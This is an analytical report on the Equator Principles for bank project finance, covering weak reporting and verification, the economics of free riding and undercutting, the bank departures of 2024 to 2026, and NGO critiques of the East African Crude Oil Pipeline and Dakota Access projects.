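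The department's report lists three Category B projects that had no independent review: an agricultural development in Cameroon, electricity substations in Iraq and a road in Angola. EP4 allows this, since it requires the review for Category B only "as appropriate". Because of this disclosure, a journalist or a resident could ask why a review was not appropriate for the road in Angola. The department also reports having 16 full-time equivalent staff for environmental and social work. Its report shows that publishing each project's category is feasible, at least for a public body with seven deals. It does not show whether any of the seven borrowers later kept its promises.

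### The absence of verification

The Office of the Equator Principles publishes the reports as the banks supply them. It checks their form and minimum content but, according to Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*, does not verify the data or how banks apply the Principles. A bank could therefore leave a disastrous deal out of its report and still pass the check.

The published record contains at least one apparent error. Equator Principles' *KfW IPEX-Bank GmbH (2025)* lists the project "Tashkent Solar PV and BESS" in Australia, although Tashkent is the capital of Uzbekistan. The error is harmless, but an outside check of the list would probably have caught it. The German bank named only six projects in that list and withheld 27.

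HSBC warns readers not to rely on its *2024 Equator Principles report*. The bank prepares it for "the sole purpose of fulfilling the reporting requirements", describes it as not comprehensive, and states that nobody has independently verified it, apart from any exceptions set out in the report. According to a footnote, HSBC assesses projects in Designated Countries only under local law. EP4 also requires banks to consider whether a project there has specific risks that call for the IFC Performance Standards as guidance. Either the footnote simplifies what HSBC does or the bank was applying a narrower test than EP4 sets, and readers cannot tell which.

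BNP Paribas has gone further by publishing the findings of its first Independent Review, which it carried out in 2026. An internal consulting team, separate from the staff who apply the Principles, examined the bank's procedures and a sample of eight deals. The team found the bank generally well equipped but recommended stronger governance at group level, more uniform practice across the group, and better screening of corporate loans to see whether the Principles apply to them. Any loan that the screening misses would also be missing from the bank's reported totals. The published summary discloses the bank's conduct, including weaknesses, but it is limited as proof because the reviewers work for the bank and the summary does not identify the eight deals or describe how the bank handled each of them.

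### How the reporting duties grew

The first version of the Principles, in 2003, did not require banks to report anything. The 2006 revision introduced annual public reporting on implementation, and the 2013 revision added project names. By 2022 the official website had a searchable database of the reports.

In *The structuration of issue-based fields*, O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer trace the first part of this history, from 2003 to 2008. Their case study examines how the conflict between the aims of NGOs and those of the signatory banks changed what the banks were willing to account for. They conclude that the NGOs advanced reporting in an industry that had previously shown little inclination to account for its wider effects on society. But they also found that the banks, which had the resources to write the rules, could shape a new and still vague issue largely to suit themselves. A single case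 cannot show how much the banks would have disclosed without the NGOs' campaigns, though the banks had no reporting duty in 2003, which suggests they would have disclosed less.

The study ends before project names became compulsory, but the later revisions followed a similar course. NGOs asked for names, and the banks agreed to provide them with the client's consent. BNP Paribas co-led the task force that worked on the reporting rules for the 2013 version, and more than 20 signatories took part. The banks therefore had a large part in deciding what they would have to report.

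The 2019 revision, EP4, went slightly further on disclosure. The Equator Principles Association's *EPA response to feedback received during review of EPs* (2019) lists "named reporting" of corporate loans among the improvements in EP4, but the final text only encourages it.

### Missing names and the case for confidentiality

A project's name lets people connect a loan to a place. Villagers who know that six banks financed their dam can write to all six, and a researcher can compare what the banks promised with what happened there. Without the name, readers can't match the bank's report to the company's published impact assessment.

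Geelen and Brightwell (2018), in *The seven biggest problems with current reporting under the Equator Principles*, counted for BankTrack how many transactions banks had named. In the most recent year available to them, banks reported 1,137 transactions and named 638 of them, or 56 per cent. That percentage is somewhat unfair to the banks, because the total includes 257 advisory mandates and corporate loans that they were not required to name. Banks named at most 72.5 per cent of the other 880 transactions, which were project finance deals.

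Banks varied widely around this average. Of the 68 banks with at least one project finance deal, 37 named every project and ten named none, including Mexico's Banco Mercantil del Norte, which had financed 32 projects.

Geelen and Brightwell also found that twelve signatories had lent to the Dakota Access pipeline. Ten named it, but Natixis and Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation did not. Geelen and Brightwell infer that some banks try harder than others to obtain the client's consent, which is plausible because all twelve had the same client and the same loan. Differences in national law could also explain it, because Annex B allows a bank to withhold a name on that ground, and Natixis is French and Sumitomo Mitsui is Japanese.

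To reduce this inconsistency, EP4 calls for the lead arranger or environmental agent to ask for consent on behalf of all the banks in the syndicate. If that is not feasible, each bank should ask separately by financial close. A single request should produce more consistent answers, but a client can also more easily keep the whole syndicate out of the record by refusing it. Previously, a persistent bank might have obtained consent on its own.

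The banks justify confidentiality by their obligations to clients and to the law. According to the official website, they need not publish information that could be financially or commercially sensitive for them or a client, or that would be illegal to disclose. These reasons are serious, because a bank that breaches a confidentiality agreement by naming a project could be sued for damages, and it has no choice where disclosure is illegal.

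They don't justify everything that banks withhold, however. BankTrack's *Equator Principles Financial Institutions' reporting requirements* proposes that banks make publication of the project's name a term of the loan agreement. Lenders already ask borrowers for far more intrusive promises, such as access to their sites and books. A bank that was alone in insisting on this term might lose some clients, but if Annex B made it compulsory, no client could avoid it by moving to another signatory. Concern about naming projects is also no reason to withhold totals, since the number of breaches a bank found in a year would rarely identify anyone unless the bank had very few loans.

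BankTrack's page also has a table, last updated in August 2023, showing what percentage of its project finance deals each bank has named. The official site has since fixed one of the defects that Geelen and Brightwell described. In 2018, readers could only look up one bank at a time, and the site deleted reports after two years. Equator Principles' *EPFI Reporting Database* now has a single table of project names that readers can sort and filter, and it includes banks that have left the group.

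Matching entries for the same project remains difficult. In 2018, a bauxite mine in Guinea appeared under four different names. Société Générale listed a "Project Grizzly" in the United States for 2024, and KfW IPEX-Bank listed a "Project Grizzly: Battery Energy Storage System" there for 2025. These could be two stages of one project or two projects with the same code name.

The information also arrives late. Most banks report at the end of June, so a loan that closed in January 2025 might not have become public until June 2026. By then the lenders would have lost much of the leverage they had before releasing the money. Geelen and Brightwell want banks to publish names at least quarterly and eventually to name projects before financing them, so that local people can raise objections in time.

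### Totals for all signatories

Since 2023 the Equator Principles Association has also published combined figures for the banks. Its first such report, *Activity Report 2022*, counted 1,336 project finance deals and project-related corporate loans in 2022, 86 more than the year before. Of these, 208 were in Category A, 797 in Category B and 331 in Category C. Category A deals were much more common outside the Designated Countries. Power was the largest sector, with 46 per cent of the deals. Of the power deals whose type was known, 83 per cent were for renewable energy. Banks had supplied names for 403 (64 per cent) of 632 power deals, a total that also includes refinancings and acquisitions.

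These totals count each bank's loan separately, so if six signatories share the loan for the dam, it counts as six transactions. The totals can therefore rise because syndicates get larger as well as because there are more projects. Any errors in the banks' own reports also carry over into the totals, which the association compiled by hand without data from three signatories.

The second report, covering 2023, came out at the annual meeting in November 2024 (Equator Principles, 2024). The third followed in October 2025 and counted 25 per cent more transactions in 2024 than in 2023, an increase that Equator Principles (2025) attributed to the "growing adoption and influence" of the Principles. Growing adoption is a doubtful explanation, because the group had 138 members at the end of 2022 and, by UK Export Finance's count, about 130 in mid-2025. The remaining banks must have reported more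 deals on average, which could reflect a boom in renewable power, larger syndicates, the wider scope of EP4 or more thorough reporting. The total does not show which, and none of these would mean that banks had become stricter with their borrowers.

A report on 2025 would be due at the annual meeting in autumn 2026. For now, that year's figures are available only from individual banks, and some rose steeply. NatWest Group's *Equator Principles* lists 45 project finance deals in 2025, up from 28 in 2024, all of them in Europe and the United States.

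## Free riding, undercutting and leaving the group

Since nobody verifies the banks' reports, a signatory could approve the dam with a weak resettlement plan, describe careful procedures in its next annual report and stay on the list of signatories. It would be free riding on the reputation that other banks pay to earn.

An undercutter is a lender outside the group that takes business on terms signatories would refuse. It could offer the dam company a loan with no conditions on resettlement without breaking any promise. A bank that leaves the group drops its obligations and can no longer call itself a signatory. It may keep lending as carefully as before, or it may start undercutting the banks that stayed.

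Remedies for one of these problems can make another worse. Closer checks catch free riders, but they also make membership more expensive, so some banks may leave and compete with the group.

### A good name as a club good

In economics, a club good is something, such as a golf course, that many people can use at once without using it up, but from which its owners can exclude others. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) treats voluntary environmental programmes as clubs whose members share a reputation. All 126 signatories can use the Equator name without using it up, and banks that have not signed cannot use it.

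The Equator Principles name has value because outsiders can't easily see how a bank lends. An investor who would prefer a careful bank has no access to the loan files, and a careful bank has trouble proving that it is careful. Potoski and Prakash describe this as a market failure caused by lack of information. Some firms would pay to behave better if they were rewarded for it, but the people willing to reward them can't tell which firms deserve it. A club with a trustworthy name lets those people identify such firms by their membership.

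The annual membership fee is tiny next to the cost of applying the principles, which includes environmental specialists, delayed deals and lost clients. The secretariat will notice if a bank doesn't pay its fee, but perhaps nobody will notice if it skimps on applying the principles.

Shirkers reduce the value of the name for every member, because outsiders can't tell which members are shirking. If the public believes that nine in ten signatories are careful, and scandals then convince it that only half are, it will trust every signatory less, including those that did nothing wrong. The careful banks still bear the full cost of compliance but get a smaller reward for it, so some of them cut corners or leave, and the share of careful signatories falls further.

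Strict standards make a club's name more impressive but attract fewer members. A larger membership makes the name better known, but eventually so many firms carry it that it distinguishes none of them. The economics paper *Green Clubs* (van 't Veld and Kotchen, 2010) models the tension between this crowding and free riding. The strategy on the Equator Principles website states an ambition for the framework to cover every project in the world one day. If that happened, signing would no longer set a bank apart, but no bank could undercut the signatories by financing projects outside the framework.

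Potoski and Prakash also point out that a club has to convince outsiders that it won't quietly relax its standards once it has a reputation, and convince members that it won't tighten them once it has become hard to leave. One safeguard they mention is requiring a supermajority vote for changes, and the signatories have a two-thirds rule. That rule offers little reassurance to a bank that objects to the new membership rules of 2024, but such a bank can leave.

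### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The classic test of a club without sanctions is Responsible Care, a programme that the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US industry's trade association, created in October 1989. During the 1980s, the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so each company's reputation depended on how the others behaved.

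*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, describes the rules of Responsible Care, which resemble the Equator Principles in several ways. Six codes listed more than 100 management practices that companies had to follow, but set no required results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, and a company could have complied by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel members but had never done so over Responsible Care, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

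King and Lenox could measure results without relying on the club, which no one studying banks could do, because US law requires factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals to a public register. The study used data for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and sector would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its type, and each company's score was an average over its plants.

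Larger and better-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, as were companies that were dirtier than their sector's norm. King and Lenox had expected dirtier companies to be more likely to join, because a company with a bad record gains the most from sharing other companies' reputation. After 1990, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.

The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies. That analysis could estimate the programme's effect only from companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up. They also acknowledge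 that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies and so looked dirtier at the start.

Over the whole period, the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, companies outside the programme cut emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old rate. One of King and Lenox's interpretations is that Responsible Care drew outside attention to companies that had not joined. If so, the programme may have done some good by putting pressure on non-members, even as its name protected members from scrutiny.

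The Equator Principles should benefit from being separate from trade association membership. Every member of the chemical association had to adopt Responsible Care, so a company that joined for the lobbying in Washington also had to take on an environmental programme. A bank signs the Principles for their own sake. But project loans have no equivalent of the emissions register, so a bank's poor performance is harder to see than a chemical company's.

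For contrast, King and Lenox point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body. It twice revealed its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They hypothesize that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it.

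The chemical industry later moved in that direction. It responded to the research in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal government report credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

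Evidence from other programmes gives some support for outside audits. Potoski and Prakash report that ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires a third-party audit, has modestly improved performance in several countries. They list Responsible Care and a programme for American ski resorts among the failures. But the programmes differ in many ways besides auditing, so this comparison alone cannot show that audits made the difference.

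### When it pays a bank to comply

A bank that considers only costs will comply when the cost of compliance (C) is less than the chance of detection (p) multiplied by the penalty (L).

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that insisting on a proper resettlement plan for the dam would cost one bank US$2 million in staff time, delay and the risk of losing the client. If the bank accepts a weak plan, there is a 5 per cent chance that an outsider discovers and publicises it, and the resulting campaign and lost business would cost the bank US$20 million. The expected penalty is 5 per cent of US$20 million, or US$1 million. This is less than the US$2 million the bank saves, so it accepts the weak plan.

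| Invented situation | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | What the bank does if compliance costs US$2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | US$20 million | US$1 million | Cuts corners |
| An outside reviewer checks deals and publishes failures by name | 13% | US$20 million | US$2.6 million | Complies |
| An international campaign targets the dam | 50% | US$40 million | US$20 million | Complies |
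| No campaigner has heard of the dam | 1% | US$20 million | US$0.2 million | Cuts corners |
| The group can delist a bank for a bad loan | 5% | US$35 million | US$1.75 million | Cuts corners |
| Delisting for bad loans and an outside reviewer | 13% | US$35 million | US$4.55 million | Complies |

Verification raises the chance of detection. The 13 per cent in the table assumes that the reviewer examines ten of the bank's 60 deals and recognises a weak plan half the time, which adds about 8 percentage points to the original 5 per cent. But the result also depends on the penalty after discovery, and the group's present Independent Review has no published sanction. If a bad finding costs the bank only US$1 million in embarrassment, the review adds about US$80,000 to the expected penalty and the bank still cuts corners.

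Attention from NGOs has such a large effect in the table because it raises both the chance that a bad project is detected and the penalty its lenders face. However, campaigners can only follow a few projects at a time.

Threatening to delist a bank for a bad loan would increase the penalty, here by US$15 million, but this alone would not change the bank's decision, because a breach would still be unlikely to come to light. Delisting also can't cost a bank more than the Equator name is worth to it, so a bank already thinking of leaving would have little fear of expulsion. The group's existing threat to delist banks for missing reports is far more effective within its narrow field, because the secretariat is certain to notice a missing report and filing a report costs little.

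Undercutting raises the cost of compliance, because a signatory that insists on a better plan will probably lose the client if a lender outside the group offers the dam company easier terms. Suppose the cost rises from US$2 million to US$5 million. Even outside review combined with delisting is then too weak, because the expected penalty is only US$4.55 million. Competition from outside the group therefore also encourages free riding within it. Compliance costs a bank almost nothing, however, when the client has to meet the IFC's standards anyway, for example because the IFC is also a lender.

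Potoski and Prakash note that firms sometimes break their promises because they lack the staff or knowledge to keep them, rather than by calculation, and that some scholars expect shared professional norms to restrain members better than penalties would. A small bank with one environmental specialist may misjudge a resettlement plan in good faith, and a larger fine would not improve its judgement. Probation suits that problem better. Senegal's BNDE spent two years, from July 2024 to June 2026, strengthening its environmental and social management before the Steering Committee approved it as a Full Signatory on 1 September 2026, according to allAfrica's *La Bnde devient signataire des Equator Principles*.

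### How co-lenders check one another

Banks that share a large project loan have a check on free riding that chemical companies don't. Suppose the US$900 million dam needs six signatory banks at US$150 million each, and five of them take the Principles seriously. Each of the five must refuse to lend if the company won't comply, so the company needs a resettlement plan that satisfies all five. Even if the sixth bank is a free rider with no interest in resettlement, it lends to a project with a proper plan, because all six banks are financing the same dam.

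The co-lenders can also all read the independent consultant's report, so if one bank wants to overlook a problem, its five competitors can still see it. A non-signatory that joins the syndicate would normally lend under the same covenants, which extends the Principles to banks that never adopted them. But checking is expensive, and every bank would prefer that another do it. If five of the six banks trust the environmental agent, only one bank has reviewed the project.

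The check weakens as the company finds money elsewhere. If lenders outside the group, such as banks that have not signed or investors in project bonds, offer US$450 million, the company needs only three of the six signatories and can approach the most lenient three. If they offer the whole US$900 million, it needs none. The group's large market share in its early years therefore mattered, because the sponsor of a very large project would have struggled to raise the money without its members.

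Smaller projects may not need a syndicate. A single bank can finance a US$40 million solar plant, for example. The Principles still apply, but no co-lender will read the file.

Sharing a corporate loan among several banks can even remove the obligation. If six banks each commit US$40 million to a US$240 million loan for a mine, each commitment is below the US$50 million threshold, so none of the banks has to apply the Principles, though a single bank making the whole loan would have to. A mining company with a strong balance sheet can also avoid the rules altogether by borrowing for general corporate purposes.

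A syndicate full of signatories offers no protection if they are all lenient. In *Equator Principles Re-Launched* (2006), the NGO network BankTrack complained that most of the institutions bidding to finance Sakhalin II, an oil and gas project in Russia that it considered in breach of the Principles, were signatories. The banks may have disagreed, but BankTrack was already asking for a procedure against free riders four years before the first delisting rules.

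### The departures of 2024 to 2026

The Dutch development bank FMO announced on 2 January 2024 that it was leaving, the day after the group's new legal structure took effect. By 5 March the official website no longer listed JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo as signatories, as Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024) reported for Reuters. Citi had helped write the Principles. Nordea, a Nordic bank that had signed in 2007, left in April 2026, according to BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026).

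| Institution | Stated reason for leaving | What it said it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| FMO | Members had to become signatories under the new structure, which prompted a reassessment; law increasingly covers the same ground; closer work with other European development lenders | The IFC Performance Standards for higher-risk deals |
| JPMorgan | Its own experts and processes make membership unnecessary | In-house standards aligned with the Principles |
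| Citi | The group's restructuring | An unchanged commitment to best practice |
| Bank of America | No direct reason, but a reference to its "ability to make independent risk decisions" | The Principles' objectives, as part of its risk policy |
| Wells Fargo | The group's restructuring | "Consideration" of the Principles "where we deem appropriate" |
| Nordea | Environmental and social risks are now part of its internal credit processes | Stringent criteria for all project finance decisions |

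The number of signatories fell from 138 to 126. Net Zero Investor's *Nordea exits environmental project finance network* counted ten voluntary exits in 2024, up from five the year before. BNDE and at least five others joined between June 2024 and July 2025: Banco de Bogotá, Bank of Kaohsiung, Bpifrance Assurance Export, Commerzbank and Garanti BBVA, according to announcements by the Equator Principles (2025). Since the list still shrank by 12, at least 18 institutions must have left it. One was Bank of Kaohsiung, which signed in March 2025 and left before Nordea did, too early to have completed a probation of the usual length.

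The count also gives JPMorgan and BNDE equal weight, although JPMorgan can finance far larger projects. But the number of transactions members reported rose to 1,838 in the year the American banks left, so the group did not shrink by every measure.

### Why the banks left

The new signatory rules could explain the timing of the exits. Membership previously continued by default, but from January 2024 members had to sign up again, which gave their lawyers and senior managers a reason to ask whether they should. FMO (2024) called the change "a logical moment" to reassess its commitment, and Citi and Wells Fargo gave the restructuring as their reason for leaving. Voluntary exits also doubled in 2024, which fits this explanation. But Barclays, HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Royal Bank of Canada faced the same change and were still on the list in March 2024, so the restructuring alone does not explain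 why four of the biggest American banks left while these competitors stayed.

Political pressure in the United States could explain that difference. Jessop and colleagues noted that Republican politicians had been suggesting that membership of environmental groups could breach antitrust law. JPMorgan's spokesperson told them that the bank was "never bound by third-party dictates or approvals", which a bank might want on record if it feared being accused of collusion. The Principles' own rules forbid collective boycotts, so a lawsuit might well have failed, but an investigation can be costly even for a bank that expects to win.

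In Sierra Club's *Big 4 US Banks Abandon Standards to Protect Environment and Communities*, BankTrack's director Johan Frijns called the exits "sudden, quiet and coordinated" and blamed fear of a political backlash. Their leaving at the same time is only weak evidence of coordination, because all four banks faced the same new rules on the same date. None of them cited politics as its reason. The Sierra Club says Bank of America had also dropped its explicit bans on financing coal and Arctic drilling projects, and JPMorgan had recently left an investor group on climate. These moves suggest a wider retreat from public environmental commitments, which a change in one group's membership rules would not have caused.

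The same four banks, along with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, also left the UN-backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024 and January 2025, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. Political pressure is easier to trace in those exits because the Texas attorney general was reviewing four of the six banks over an alleged boycott of oil and gas companies. His office announced the end of those reviews within hours of JPMorgan's exit.

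When FMO and Nordea left, both said, in different ways, that they had outgrown the Principles. American politics is a poor explanation for their departures. FMO has better evidence for its claim. It applies the IFC Performance Standards to higher-risk deals in both project and corporate finance, which goes beyond what EP4 requires, and it operates under EU and national rules that increasingly cover the same subjects. It also promised to keep promoting the Principles among the financial institutions it lends to. Nordea said only in general terms that its risk management had matured.

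Strong internal rules explain why a bank might no longer need the Principles, but not why it would bother to leave. If Nordea's own standards are at least as strict, compliance should add almost no work or expense, and it can easily afford the fee. It may have found other parts of membership burdensome, such as the annual reporting, the Independent Review or the limits on changing its policy later, or it may have concluded that the name was no longer worth the paperwork.

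That benefit varies widely between banks. According to allAfrica, BNDE, a Senegalese development bank, expects full status to strengthen its credibility with international partners and ease its access to credit lines that depend on strict environmental and social standards. Potoski and Prakash observe that membership is worth most to firms with few other ways to show their quality. That describes BNDE but not JPMorgan. If this is the main reason, the group will tend to lose large, well-known banks and gain smaller ones, and sponsors of the biggest projects will find it easier to raise money outside it.

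The American banks probably left for more than one reason. The new rules forced every member to decide again whether to stay, and staying had become politically harder in the United States. Regulation and internal policy probably mattered more for the European institutions.

All six said they would keep standards of some kind, but outsiders will find this hard to check because a bank that has left no longer has to publish its deals under Principle 10 or undergo an Independent Review. Signatories' conditions will still apply to projects it finances alongside them. But when it lends alone or with other banks that have left, the borrower needs to satisfy only the bank's own policy, which the bank can change without a vote or an announcement.

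## NGO criticism and the missing complaint procedure

No public authority supervises how banks apply the Equator Principles, so most outside scrutiny comes from NGOs. They make three claims that people often conflate: banks break the Principles, the Principles permit harmful projects even when banks follow them, and people harmed by a project have nowhere to complain about its lenders. The problems they allege need different remedies. A bank could follow every rule and still finance an oil field, and stricter rules alone would not give the people living there a way to challenge a breach.

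### Missing evidence of compliance

The broadest test of compliance is BankTrack's *Trust Us, We're Equator Banks* (2020). BankTrack started with the projects that signatories had named on the official website for their latest reporting year, which ended in 2017 or 2018. It kept projects in sectors it considered high-risk, mainly fossil fuels, hydropower and mining, and dropped those in Designated Countries, except countries with large indigenous populations, such as Australia, Canada and the United States. The remaining 37 projects are not a random sample of what the banks finance.

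For each project, BankTrack searched online for a process for consulting local people and a grievance mechanism, both of which the Principles require. It then asked the 30 banks that had reported financing the projects to point out anything it had missed. Seventeen sent comments, and BankTrack made nine corrections. It accepted a bank's claim that a process existed only if the bank could provide a link.

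BankTrack found evidence of consultation at 18 projects and of a grievance mechanism at 17. It found evidence of neither at 16 projects. It reports that at least one of the two was missing at 24 projects, or 65 per cent, although its project-by-project results add up to 23.

BankTrack acknowledges that a company may have consulted villagers and told them how to complain without putting any of this online. For seven projects, banks told BankTrack that a process or its records existed but that they could not share them. If all these assurances are true, the number of projects with a gap falls from 23 to 17, still nearly half the sample.

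The gaps were also unevenly spread across the categories, as a count from BankTrack's results shows.

| Category | Projects | Both processes found | At least one missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Unknown to BankTrack | 18 | 3 | 15 |

Banks vouched for two of the three Category A projects with gaps. One was the Tujuh Bukit gold mine in Indonesia, in an area with recent reports of attacks on people defending their land. The Principles require a grievance mechanism for Category B projects only "as appropriate", so some of the gaps at those projects may not be breaches. Most of the gaps were at projects whose category BankTrack could not establish, and little public information of any kind tends to be available about such projects. For example, BankTrack found no website for one hydropower scheme in Albania and two in Colombia. The study therefore partly measures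 how much companies publish.

It may also be too generous, because BankTrack counted a grievance mechanism as present without checking whether it worked. *Trust Us, We're Equator Banks Part II*, BankTrack's follow-up on nine projects, found no detailed information at seven of them about the mechanism or how to file a complaint.

The results somewhat support the idea that co-lenders check one another. Of the 16 projects with neither process, 14 had only one signatory that reported financing them. Of the 14 projects with both, half had two or more. But bigger projects attract more lenders and publish more documents, and some lenders may not have reported their loans.

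The study cannot establish a rate of non-compliance, but it shows that outsiders often could not confirm that two basic requirements were met at projects where they matter a great deal. The banks answer that the processes exist but are confidential. That answer is weak for grievance mechanisms in particular, because people have to know about a mechanism to use it.

The signatories had already had a chance to deal with this during the review that led to EP4, when the consultancy ERM proposed that the Equator Principles Association validate the banks' reports and set sanctions for serious reporting failures. The Association replied in its *EPA Response to Feedback During Review of the EPs* (2019) that external validation was "not under consideration at this time". It also declined ERM's proposals for regular audits and a probationary period for new members. It has since introduced versions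 of both (the Independent Review and probation), but it still does not validate the reports.

### The East African Crude Oil Pipeline

A study of a single project can go into more detail. The East African Crude Oil Pipeline is a 1,443-kilometre heated pipeline from Uganda to the port of Tanga in Tanzania. TotalEnergies owns 62 per cent of it. Around 13,000 households have lost or will lose land to the pipeline, according to *Assessment of East African Crude Oil Pipeline (EACOP) and Associated Facilities’ Compliance* (2022), which Inclusive Development International produced with BankTrack and the Ugandan organisation AFIEGO.

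The assessment is strongest on land. When a company values land for compensation, it sets a cut-off date, after which it will not pay for new crops or buildings. The IFC's fifth Performance Standard requires the company to keep the wait between that date and payment short. Inclusive Development International reports that the cut-off dates along the route began in mid-2019 and that three years later the owners had still received nothing. TotalEnergies had claimed in some forums that people could keep using their land, but it told Oxfam that they should not plant new perennial crops. An article in the journal *Energy Research & Social Science* also concluded that the project had failed to keep the wait short.

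Another allegation is that the impact assessment did not calculate the project's greenhouse gas emissions or analyze ways to reduce them, which is easy to check because the assessment is published. The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, an independent expert body, had called an early version "not fit for purpose" and found that the revision only partly fixed the problems.

Other parts show a breach less convincingly. The NGOs object that the exported oil would cause about 34 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, but EP4's threshold counts only emissions from the project itself and from the energy it buys, so their objection is to the rules themselves.

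The authors also campaigned against the pipeline. They drew on existing studies, many by other NGOs, and did not set out a scoring method under which the project could have passed. AFIEGO was suing Ugandan authorities over a connected oil field, and police had arrested six of its members, including its director. It therefore had first-hand knowledge of the repression it described and a stake in the findings. EACOP, the pipeline company, says the project meets the Equator Principles and the IFC's standards.

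In July 2022 the assessment could not show that a lender had broken its promise, because the banks had not yet made the loan. Two signatories, Standard Bank and Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, were only advising on the financing. Twenty commercial banks had publicly ruled out support. Standard Chartered later confirmed it was not involved, and Standard Bank made its participation conditional on the project meeting the Principles, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *East African oil pipeline faces another blow as Standard Chartered refuses financing*.

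Standard Bank then lent in the first round of outside financing, which the pipeline company announced in March 2025, allAfrica reported. The bank must have concluded that the project complied, perhaps after improvements or with deviations it considered justified. Equator Principles' *Standard Bank Group (2025)* lists one oil and gas deal among the bank's 15 project finance deals that year, and that deal may be the pipeline. The reporting rules do not require the bank to publish the findings it relied on, so outsiders cannot compare its reasons with the NGOs'.

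### Dakota Access and the limits of EP4

The Dakota Access pipeline, which carries crude oil from North Dakota to Illinois, became the best-known example of a harmful project that the Principles allowed. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe opposed its crossing of the Missouri River just upstream of the tribe's reservation, and thousands of people joined protest camps there in 2016. Many signatories lent to the project. EP3 treated compliance with US law as sufficient, so these banks did not have to assess whether the tribe had consented under the IFC's seventh Performance Standard.

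In November 2016 civil society groups asked the Association to strengthen its climate commitments and halt funding for the pipeline. The following year BankTrack, other NGOs and indigenous organisations launched the "Equator Banks, Act!" campaign to get signatories to stop financing new fossil fuel projects and to protect indigenous peoples' rights. In June 2017 ten signatory banks also wrote to the secretariat about the rules for Designated Countries. Later that year the signatories decided to revise the Principles.

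Three consultancies advised the Association on indigenous rights. ERM wanted the same rule on consent in every country. Shift wanted to abolish the Designated Country distinction. BSR, which consulted outsiders on the draft, recommended applying the seventh Performance Standard worldwide but keeping the distinction for the other standards, partly because the laws of rich countries often go further than the IFC's standards.

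The signatories kept the distinction and required an evaluation against the seventh standard in every country. The Equator Principles Association called this "a substantial move forward" but noted that it had only partly accepted BSR's recommendation.

If banks were considering Dakota Access today, they could no longer rely on the US permits alone. They might still argue that the crossing did not affect land where the standard requires consent. Even if the tribe's consent was required and missing, they could accept a justified deviation and lend.

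The campaign's other aim failed. EP4 requires climate risk assessments but excludes no fuel or sector. *The Equator Principles have two big problems* (Brightwell, Bugalski and Day, October 2022) counted 195 new fossil fuel projects that signatories had reported financing since 2016.

### The Association's case against exclusions

The Equator Principles Association's *Open Response to BankTrack and Colleagues* (2021) explained why the signatories would not ban any type of project. It argued that the Principles are a framework for managing risk and that each bank decides which sectors it will finance. The Association then had 126 members in 38 countries, including development banks and export credit agencies that operate under very different laws. A common baseline helps inexperienced banks build their skills and leaves the others free to go further. EP4 also gives a bank information for its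 decision, including whether a project is compatible with the host country's climate plan.

A year later, the Equator Principles Association added in its *Open Response to BankTrack and Colleagues* (2022) that it could have the greatest impact by including the widest membership.

The argument is strongest for harm to people near a project. Suppose the group banned coal and a bank in a coal-dependent country left. The bank could then finance a coal plant without a proper resettlement plan, and the villagers it displaced would be worse off than under the present rules.

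This argument is much weaker for climate change, because even an excellent resettlement plan barely changes a coal plant's carbon dioxide emissions. The analysis EP4 requires may persuade a bank to refuse the loan, but EP4 sets no consequence for a bad result, so a bank can finance a project even after finding that it conflicts with the host country's climate plan. A ban would not help the climate if other lenders replaced the signatories' money, but the Association did not show that they would.

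Signatories may adopt stricter standards, but a bank that finances a gas field can still tell the public that it follows the Equator Principles. Critics argue that the shared name gives respectability to projects that some signatories refuse to finance.

### Complaints about companies and about banks

The dispute over complaints is partly about who should hear them. The borrower is responsible for a project-level grievance mechanism, while an initiative-level one would handle complaints that a signatory had failed to apply the Principles. Individual banks can also run their own mechanisms.

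| Who hears the complaint | Example from the hypothetical dam | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| The company (project level) | A farmer has not received the replacement field he was promised | Required for Category A, and for Category B "as appropriate" |
| The bank (bank level) | The bank ignored warnings about the resettlement | Each bank decides |
| An office for all signatories (initiative level) | The bank accepted a resettlement plan that the Principles did not allow | No such office exists |

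Project-level complaint mechanisms can settle many ordinary disputes quickly, because the company controls the land, the machinery and the compensation money. They work badly when complaints concern the company's own staff. According to Inclusive Development International, people along the East African pipeline told researchers that the staff who received complaints were often the ones accused of the harm. The project's internal documents also listed complaints as resolved when people gave up on them.

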